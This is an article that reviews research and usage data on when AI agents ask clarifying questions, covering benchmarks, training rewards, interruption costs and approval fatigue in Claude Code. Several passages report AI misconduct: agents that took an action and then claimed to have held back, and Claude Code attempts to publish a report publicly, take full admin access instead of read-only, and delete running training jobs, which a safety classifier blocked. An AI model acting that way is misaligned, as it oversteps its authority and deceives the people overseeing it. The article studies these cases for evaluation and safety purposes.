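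The new scores don't show how many questions the models asked. An agent could solve 80% of the tasks by asking fifty questions on each. The scores also don't show how reliable a single run is. If an agent solves 80% of tasks at least once in three attempts, its success rate per run could be anywhere from 27% to 80%. Developers can also practise on similar tasks, because 200 of the 300 are public.

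### What Ask-F1 can't show

Ask-F1 counts irrelevant questions, but every task in HiL-Bench contains blockers, so the score can't show whether an agent also asks when nothing is missing. An agent with a perfect score might still question every traveller who has given an exact date and flight number.

Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, whatever the consequences. Suppose a task has four blockers. Agent A asks two relevant questions and resolves two blockers, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Agent B asks eight questions, four of which resolve all the blockers, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%. If an unresolved blocker is as bad as fifty questions, A's result is as bad as 102 questions and B's is as bad as 8. If an unresolved blocker is only as bad as two questions, A's total falls to 6 and B's stays at 8. The equal weighting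 matters even more if the score becomes a training target, as it did when Elfeki and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1.

The simulated person is unusually helpful because it answers at once, never makes a mistake about what it wants and doesn't get tired of questions. But it is also unusually strict, rejecting broad questions that a colleague might answer usefully and resolving only one blocker when a message covers two. A booking agent that sensibly asked for the date and time together would get half the credit. The system prompt also tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and when to ask, so the scores may overstate how well an agent would do without those instructions.

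Other benchmarks fix some of these problems, though none of the four below uses real people to answer the agent's questions.

### Complete and incomplete versions of the same task

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. The agent should complete one task in each pair but not the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. For example, the request may lack a detail, two records may conflict, or a tool may fail. To pass the altered version, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification without first taking the action in question.

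The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always stops scores 0. An agent that stops at random with probability s gets both versions right with probability s(1 − s), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Acts when it should | Stops when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
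| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same paired accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.7 would be well ahead on a test with only incomplete tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be ahead on one with only complete tasks.

The asking rule implies that agents should stop more readily when a mistake is hard to undo, but the models stopped correctly slightly less often on altered tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email (58.5%), than on those that only involved reporting information (61.8%). Conflicting evidence was the hardest kind of problem, with an average paired accuracy of 28%, and missing tools were the easiest, with 67%.

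The test checks the agent's actions as well as its final message, and both checks are needed. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of the altered tasks, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent didn't act, but it also didn't say that it had stopped or ask for anything, so the user would be left waiting.

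A run ends when the agent refuses or asks a question, so the test doesn't show whether the question was useful or whether the agent could have used the answer. A refusal earns the same credit as a useful question. Each model attempted each task only once.

### When the agent could find the answer itself

An agent shouldn't ask for something it can look up, but the blocker rules in HiL-Bench exclude gaps that the agent could fill this way. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, which tests the choice between asking and looking up in web searches. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, take several steps to answer and contain 463 ambiguities. For instance, a description may fit several people, or a request for "the best" may leave out the standard for judging. If the agent asks about an ambiguity, a simulated user supplies a clue. Asking at an unambiguous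 step counts as a false alarm.

Reminding agents that requests might be ambiguous improved their detection of ambiguity more than their final answers. Averaged over ten models, the F1 for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the reminder, but its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question for every fourteen tasks, but 94.7% of its questions were good. A builder therefore needs separate scores for noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer.

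Tao and colleagues also compared what nine models did at ambiguous steps:

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

This isn't a controlled comparison, because the agents chose when to search and when to ask. They may have searched most at the hardest steps, and the user's clue was designed to settle the question. But agents that search repeatedly have often already found several candidates, so they probably fail because they don't ask the user about them. Searching more didn't make up for not asking.

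*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an assistant for drivers, for whom a needless question is also a distraction. The assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules. Of the 240 tasks, 50 are ambiguous. For example, if the driver asks to go to Paris and there are several routes, the assistant should ask which one to take. But if the driver's saved preferences show that they always want the fastest, asking counts as a failure. In another 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or some data, and the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants.

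Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task three times and reported how often the assistant succeeded at least once and how often it succeeded every time. GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of the ambiguous tasks and every time on 36%. It succeeded in some runs but not others on about a third of the tasks, and failed every run on another third. No model succeeded every time on more than half of the ambiguous tasks. The stricter measure better reflects what it would be like to rely on the assistant, because drivers don't get three attempts with the best one counting.

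### Finding out which gaps matter

A test builder who removes a detail from a task can easily misjudge whether the agent needs it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) take long tasks that agents can at least partly complete, remove one or two pieces of information, and run agents on each incomplete task several times to check whether they need what was removed. Of the 285 incomplete tasks, agents always failed 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing on 70.

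They also discard tasks that are still complete after the removal. For example, "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", a different but clear request, so an agent that carries it out hasn't missed anything. Replacing a detail with vague words such as "the file" can be a harder test than deleting it, because agents often make a confident assumption about what the words refer to.

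Asking a simulated user helped every model on the 100 incomplete tasks that used online tools. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of them without asking and 78% with asking, compared with 100% of the complete versions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed about fourteen questions for each extra task it solved, while Sonnet needed about six. On code repair, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet rarely asked and stayed at 79%.

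How often agents asked also depended on how the prompt described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Being able to ask added 25.6 points to the average share of each task completed with the waiting user, but only 16.7 with the executive. The executive prompt therefore seems to have prevented useful questions as well as needless ones.

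How the gaps are sorted depends on the models that Pu and colleagues used. A stronger agent may find a file that the earlier ones could not, so it no longer needs to ask a person about that gap. A builder should repeat the trials after changing the model or its tools.

### A test that a builder can run

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these benchmarks. It uses the booking agent as an example.

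1. Collect about fifty real requests that the agent can complete when it has all the information. Run each one three times and drop those it often fails.
2. Write three versions of each request that differ in only one detail. In the complete version, the traveller writes "Friday 16 October". In the incomplete version, she writes "next Friday" and nothing else reveals the date. In the third version, she also writes "next Friday", but her calendar shows which one she means. For some requests, choose a gap that appears only during the work, such as a fare rule that forces a choice.
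3. Run the incomplete version with no way to ask. If the agent often gets it right, it can guess or find the answer, so the gap isn't a fair test of asking. Then supply the answer and confirm that the agent succeeds.
4. Write down the answer to each gap and have a person or a language model play the traveller. The traveller answers any question that a reasonable person would understand, including one that covers several details. If a language model plays the role, read a sample of its replies.
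5. Run all three versions at least three times each, with the same prompt and harness that real users will get. Use a test copy of the booking system.
6. Check the booking record as well as the conversation. On the incomplete version, the agent passes if it asks before it changes anything and then books the right flight. On the other two, it passes if it books the right flight without asking about the date. Approval requests for the fee don't count as needless questions.
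7. Report the results for each version separately, then the share of requests on which the agent passes all three versions in every run.

Fifty requests are enough to reveal large problems but not small differences. If the agent asks about 45 of 50 gaps, its true rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. Repeating the same requests shows how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't replace testing a wider range of requests.

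To compare two agents, a builder also has to estimate how often real requests have gaps, because gaps are far more common in the test than in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of real requests have a gap that only the traveller can fill, and the rest are complete. Suppose also that an agent asks at most one question per request, and that each question carries a penalty of 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
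| Gaps it asks about | 90% | 70% |
| Complete requests on which it asks needlessly | 20% | 4% |
| Questions per 1,000 requests | 235 | 73 |
| Gaps missed per 1,000 requests | 5 | 15 |
| Total cost if a missed gap is as bad as 50 questions | 485 | 823 |
| Total cost if a missed gap is as bad as 2 questions | 245 | 103 |

Agent A is better if the airline charges for changes, even though four out of five of its questions are unnecessary. If changes are free and travellers notice mistakes, agent B is better.

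## Getting an agent to ask at the right rate

A test like this may show that an agent asks too rarely, too often, or at the wrong times. The builder can then change the agent's instructions and tools, give part of the work to a second agent, or train the model. Any of these can make an agent ask more questions, but getting it to add questions only where it needs an answer is harder.

### Instructions and tools

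For HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that developers use every day, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it, partly because some harnesses discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, and Claude Code solved 3%.

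The same two models had solved 29% and 27% of tasks in the plainer research harness used for HiL-Bench. That harness's prompt tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available. If the tasks were the same, the everyday harnesses suppressed a skill the models partly had.

Trinh and colleagues then gave the agents a file of guidance on when and how to ask, repeated the guidance in the system prompt, and added a second tool for asking. The agents used the new tool much more than the built-in one. The best version of Codex solved 53% of the tasks, compared with 15% for the best version of Claude Code.

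Two changes of wording help to explain the difference. The original guidance let an agent skip a question if it believed the answer was in the codebase. The first change removed this exemption and told the agent that implicit answers in the code were not good enough. Claude Code had been treating patterns in the code as answers, and its success rate rose by 22% after the change. This must be a relative increase, because its best rate was 15%. Codex didn't improve because, according to the researchers, it was already asking about as much as it could.

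The second change kept the strict rule and told the agent that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex's questions per run rose from 0.5 with default settings to 4.7, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per run and solved 12% of tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds to direct orders, while Claude Code weighs even a strong order against its own guess about the answer. This fits the second result better than the first. Since Codex could go from 0.5 to 4.7 questions, it can't have been near its maximum before, except perhaps the maximum possible with milder wording.

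The researchers also report that an instruction that works well in one harness can make another perform worse, though they give no figures. An instruction therefore needs to be tested again in each new harness.

Removing the exemption would be a mistake in many real projects, where the codebase often contains the answer. In HiL-Bench, letting the agent look there can only hurt, because the rules ensure that the codebase never contains the answer to a blocker. *Ask Questions If Underspecified*, an instruction file for Claude Code from the security company Trail of Bits, has a similar exemption, under which the agent should not ask when a quick, low-risk look can supply the missing details. Without such an exemption, a booking agent would ask which Friday the traveller means even if her calendar showed it.

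An instruction can also include a threshold that the builder can adjust. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the model rates how underspecified the request is before each action. A rating of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the agent would be guessing at a preference the user probably has, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating reaches the threshold, the next action must be a question. The builder can make the agent ask more or less often by changing the threshold instead of rewriting the prompt, but this helps only if incomplete requests get higher ratings than complete ones.

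### A second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use a main agent to explore and edit the code, and a separate intent agent to read the record of the work so far and decide whether something is missing that only the user can supply. Edwards and Schuster tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with details removed from the descriptions. The table combines their results with figures from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study.

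| Tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | 54.8% | not given |
| One agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full description from the start | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, adding the intent agent recovered nearly all the performance lost to missing details. It also led to earlier questions. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages, when an answer tends to be more useful.

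The pair asked about 69% of the tasks and solved 66% of those. The published figures imply that an agent with no way to ask solved only about 44% of the same tasks, so the questions went mostly to tasks on which the agent would otherwise have struggled. Some of those tasks may simply have been harder, though, and only a comparison with the full descriptions of the same tasks would show whether the difficulty came from the missing details or from the tasks themselves. On the tasks the pair didn't ask about, it solved 77% and the agent with no way to ask solved 78%. The article takes this as a sign that the agent knew when it didn't need to ask, but this is weaker evidence, because two agents that both lack the missing details should do about equally well.

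Adding a second agent doesn't by itself fix the asking rate. With Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.7 questions on each, compared with 3.1 for Claude, but had the same success rate.

An independent test in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. It compared several methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. Repeated questions and questions on complete tasks count against precision. The figures are averages over four models.

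| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that lets the model ask | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Separate intent agent | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Asking when sampled programs disagree | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

The intent agent found more gaps, but a larger share of its questions were useless. These tasks involve short programs rather than repairs to large projects, so the agent had much less material to check for signs of trouble.

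Fang and colleagues propose a method called CONTRA. It first lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and the harness runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question only if, on at least one input, most programs in one group agree on a result and most in the other group agree on a different one. The agent then picks from the questions kept, one at a time, taking earlier replies into account.

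This is the same idea as planning a booking once for each Friday to see whether the date matters. Comparing programs written from the original request is less reliable, because they can also disagree when one has a bug. With GPT-5-mini, removing the program comparison lowered CONTRA's precision from 36% to 28%, and removing the check for questions that the request already answers lowered it to 26%. A builder who can't use six programs per question should at least keep the check for already answered questions.

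*Curiosity by Design* (2025) takes less compute by having a classifier judge whether a coding request is clear before another model writes a question. A classifier that reads only the opening request can catch an ambiguous date such as "next Friday", but it can't catch a problem that arises later, such as a fare rule the agent discovers halfway through a booking.

### Why training can favour a guess

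Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences between possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this discourages models from asking questions, because annotators compare only the next reply. A question looks incomplete beside a confident answer, even if the answer is based on a guess.

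Suppose ten travellers send the same ambiguous request, eight meaning the 16th and two the 9th. If they compare the replies "I've moved you to Friday the 16th" and "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?", the eight who meant the 16th will prefer the first because it has already made the change they wanted. Training on these preferences makes similar guesses more likely. It can also make models overconfident, and therefore less likely to ask.

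Zhang and colleagues instead judge a reply by whether it eventually gets users what they wanted. If the reply is a question, each simulated user answers it and the model responds before the researchers check the result. In the booking example, the guess satisfies eight travellers and the question, if all goes well, satisfies ten, so the question wins. The direct answer wins ties, but questions carry no other penalty. A question that helped only one traveller in a thousand would therefore still win, even though the other 999 had to answer it unnecessarily.

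Zhang and colleagues tested the method on factual questions, many of which had several possible answers. A version of Llama 3 that always asked first scored 31.5 on how well its final answers matched what users wanted. After further training with an ordinary reward model, which rated the questions without seeing what followed, it scored 30.9. Training with ratings that took the later turns into account raised the score to 36.5. This supports the view that single replies are a poor basis for judging questions, but it doesn't directly show that preference training made commercial models ask less, as Zhang and colleagues conjecture.

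The simulated users may also have helped too much. Asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was little to clarify. The simulated users knew the intended answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, other replies could still have given hints. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't hint at the answer, so a model trained this way may learn to ask for help that real users can't provide.

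### A reward for finding blockers

The researchers behind *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns to repeat what earns a high reward. The reward has two parts:

reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of blockers found

If an agent asks three relevant questions and two irrelevant ones on a task with four blockers, it gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the questions and 0.75 for finding three of the four blockers, a total of 1.45. The table compares this with other behaviour on the same task and gives the Ask-F1 for each.

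| Relevant questions | Irrelevant questions | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.60 | 57% |
| 4 | 46 | −2.40 | 15% |

The reward discourages endless questioning, but it scores the agent that asked six irrelevant questions above the one that asked two, while Ask-F1 ranks them the other way round. With four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and an irrelevant question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. Under the asking rule, this means a missed blocker counts as 6.5 times as bad as a question. A builder who uses this reward should change the numbers if the ratio in their own system is very different.

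The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, one on 120 database tasks and the other on 120 software tasks. They then tested both on 30 new tasks from each domain. Both improved in precision, recall and the share of tasks solved. Each also improved in the domain it hadn't trained on, though by less. The paper shows the size of these gains only in a chart.

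Thirty tasks are too few to measure such gains well. If a model solves 10 of 30, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%. Scale's announcement of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* claims that such training "can close" the gap between what models can do with full information and what they do when they have to ask, but the experiment shows that it can narrow the gap for one mid-sized model.

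The paper also concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, because a skill specific to databases would not have carried over to software. But every task in both domains had three to five blockers, so a model that learned to ask roughly four specific questions on every task would also improve in both. The gain in precision suggests that the questions became better as well as more frequent, but the experiment had no fully specified tasks, where the model should ask nothing. The reward could handle such tasks, since it would deduct 0.1 for each question.

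### Learning what to ask

Some training improves an agent's questions without teaching it when to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent before it starts work. They first measured which missing details did the most harm. Error messages seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to make the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. They also compared questions that the full problem description could answer with questions it couldn't. Users can often describe what they see, such as the web address in an error message, but not the internal state of a program.

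CLARITI's reward favours questions that are important and answerable. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with CLARITI's questions, the same as with questions from the much larger GPT-5, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often left the results unchanged or made them worse, perhaps because irrelevant replies distracted the agent. But CLARITI asks on every task, so a builder would still need a separate way to decide which tasks to use it on.

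*IntentRL* (2026) trains a model to ask about a research request before starting a longer search, and lowers its reward when it asks repeated or off-topic questions. These penalties improve the questions but don't teach the model which requests need none.

### Recognising a need or just asking more

To learn when not to ask, a model has to practise on complete requests as well as incomplete ones. The training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* includes both. Besides rewarding correct answers and informative questions, it adds or subtracts a fixed amount at the end of each conversation:

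| | The agent asks | The agent answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Based on these amounts alone, asking is the better choice if the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on questions about financial tables. One example is a question about an amount that doesn't specify the year, when the table lists both 2018 and 2019.

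| Version of the model | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Also trained with the reward | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The trained model clearly distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones to some extent, since it asks more than three times as often when the request is ambiguous. The prompted model asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous, so an instruction to ask more would probably have added mostly needless questions. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so six in ten of the trained model's questions would still be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask a question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

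Zhang and colleagues checked for the same problem in another way, by training a version of Llama 2 to choose between asking and answering. When trained only on example conversations, it asked on 12% of the questions and scored 21.3. Training on later turns raised this to 56% and the score to 24.3. A version that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4, so only 0.9 of the 3-point gain depended on asking in the right places. The model's decisions matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the random choice. It was somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer an unambiguous question (61.9% compared with 55.4%).

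A model can learn a much cleaner rule when it can easily tell what is still unknown. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an agent must work out which of several objects a user means. Before training, the model's questions were mostly offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the shopping cart, and it was no more accurate than a model that never asked. One training method, BACE, produced nearly the same policy in all five training runs. In over 99% of its decisions, the agent asked if more than one candidate was left and answered otherwise.

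GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, was less dependable on the same task. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of cases that needed two or three. Builders should repeat the training and test each result, because a single good run may not be typical. The task also differs from real requests, which rarely come with a list of candidates to count.

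Comparing an agent with random asking is useful after any change to the agent, whether or not the change involves training. Suppose a booking agent asks on 235 of 1,000 requests and catches 45 of the 50 that have a gap. Asking on 235 requests at random would catch about 12, so the agent clearly recognises when it needs to ask. The builder then adds an instruction that it must ask, and the agent asks on 600 requests and catches 47 gaps. With 365 more questions, it catches two of the five remaining gaps, about as many as it would have caught by asking on 365 of the other 765 requests at random.

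## What happens in use: interruptions, approvals and silence

A builder can count the gaps an agent misses in a test, because someone put them there. Records of real use show when the agent asked for help and when users stepped in, but nobody has marked where it should have asked. The largest published set of such records comes from Anthropic's Claude Code.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

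Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, by the complexity of the user's goal, in 500,000 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. According to a software vendor's account of the study, Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

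Accounts of the study differ on what one of its main claims, that Claude asks "more than twice as often", is comparing. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces a summary that compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* compares Claude's questions on the hardest tasks with its questions on the simplest. Anthropic makes both comparisons, and both can be true. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, a ratio of about 2.3. For the second comparison to hold, Claude must have asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

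Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stops and interruptions. These are the most common ones:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
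| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Agents stopped because a request was vague or incomplete only about one time in eight, though most tests of whether agents ask for help concentrate on such requests. They stopped most often to have the user choose between approaches. The user may want to make that choice, or the agent may have been able to make it alone.

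An independent study, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. After about 46% of prompts, users pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. The 46% figure is rough because a small language model assigned the labels, and its judgement of whether a prompt was pushback matched people's in only 79% of a test sample.

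Baumann and colleagues call the gap between their rate of asking and Anthropic's surprising. Part of it may arise because they seem to count only uses of Claude Code's built-in question tool, which would leave out questions at the end of ordinary replies. Their 3% also covers tasks of every difficulty, while Anthropic's 16.4% covers only the hardest, and developers who publish their logs may work differently from other users.

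### What the counts leave out

Neither dataset shows whether the questions were needed. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. One such feature is Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for the user to approve before it starts.

*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) is a case study of programmers using Claude Code to speed up low-level code. Claude asked the person in charge 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current result or stop. The large improvements came after the person asked their own questions, in which they rejected a limit Claude had claimed or sent it to look at another part of the system. None of these improvements came after a message that gave Claude information it lacked.

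The data also can't show how often Claude should have asked a question but didn't. A wrong guess appears in the data only if the user notices it and objects, and users often don't. Some of these guesses show up when users interrupt to supply missing context, but some of those interruptions correct mistakes that no question would have prevented.

Agents can ask often in use and still miss many of the questions they need to ask, as they do in benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved about 35% of the blockers in HiL-Bench's software tasks. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 turns on complex goals contain a gap that only the user can fill, and that Claude asks about 35 of these gaps and guesses at the other 65. It could still ask in 164 turns, more than twice the 71 in which users interrupt, with 129 of its questions about something else. If 32% of the interruptions supply context or corrections, about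 23 interruptions do so. Even if each of those exposed a missed question, these counts would not show the other 42 gaps.

An agent can also ask questions without asking about the information it is missing. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents on ambiguous instructions, a model went through three turns of questions before asking about the sorting order, which the request had not specified.

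### What an interruption costs

Each needless question disrupts the person who answers it, and its timing affects how much. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, had 16 students edit documents, summarise video clips and search the web for publications. In most trials, a full-screen window interrupted them and showed the first paragraph of a news story, for which they had to choose a headline.

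To time the interruptions, the researchers had a separate group of 25 people watch recordings of similar tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be just after a step that most of this group recognised, such as completing a correction, and the worst would be in the middle of one, such as while typing. They reasoned that finishing a step frees attention until the next step needs it, an idea that Bailey and Konstan (2006) also tested.

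The students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when interrupted at the worst moments than at the best. They rated the interrupting program 43% more respectful of their work at the best moments than at the worst. (The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction from the worst moments to the best, but a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction.) Interruptions at the best moments also caused less annoyance than those at random moments, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study supports avoiding the worst moments more strongly than searching for the best.

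Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, although the software recorded events only to the nearest second. Other research on the effects of interruptions is mixed. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) describes interruptions as typically harmful to completion time, accuracy and mood. *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers, 2019) notes that they can be harmful or beneficial.

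Unlike these news stories, an agent's question concerns work the user asked for. But someone who delegates a booking usually turns to something else, and the agent can't see whether that person is in the middle of a sentence. A question asked when the agent pauses may therefore still interrupt the user's work.

### Approving without reading

People can cope with interruptions by answering without thinking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. At the time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and people stopped checking closely what they approved. Resilient Cyber's security newsletter *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier company figure that people approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

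Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody reads the requests. An experiment in the same announcement is better evidence of whether people read them. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

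Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

These results call for some caution. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default. The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. In practice, the classifier evidently doesn't block everything, since one company that uses auto mode reports a blocked action in about 10% of its sessions.

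The experiment also suggests that harmless requests make people less attentive to dangerous ones. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more other requests. But the testers who reached fifty requests may have been those who clicked fastest, so the number of requests may not explain the whole drop.

If it does explain most of it, a builder should include the loss of attention in the cost of asking. A drop of 12 percentage points over fifty requests is about 0.24 points per request. Suppose one session in ten later contains a dangerous command, and running it would be as bad as answering 5,000 requests. Each harmless request then adds an expected loss of

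0.1 × 0.0024 × 5,000 = 1.2

The nuisance of answering the request is 1, so its effect on later attention costs more than the interruption itself.

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In the February study, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. Watching may be less effective outside software, where users can't run a test to see whether the agent got something right.

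People do seem to engage with some requests. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, or users may reject a plan in order to adjust it. But users may also find a plan easier to judge because it concerns what they want done, while judging a single command may require technical knowledge and the context of the previous twenty commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* likewise reports that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

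### Acting when it could have asked

Some of the most serious cases involve an agent that never asks. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped while Anthropic staff were using Claude Code. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. Claude could have asked first: "The upload failed. Should I try again later or save the report somewhere else?"

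In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the third, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down many processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier stopped both before they ran.

Anthropic chose these cases to show that auto mode works, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attempts happen. But a detector of ambiguous requests would have missed at least two of them, because "read-only" is not ambiguous and the user who wanted the report on an internal drive had specified its destination.

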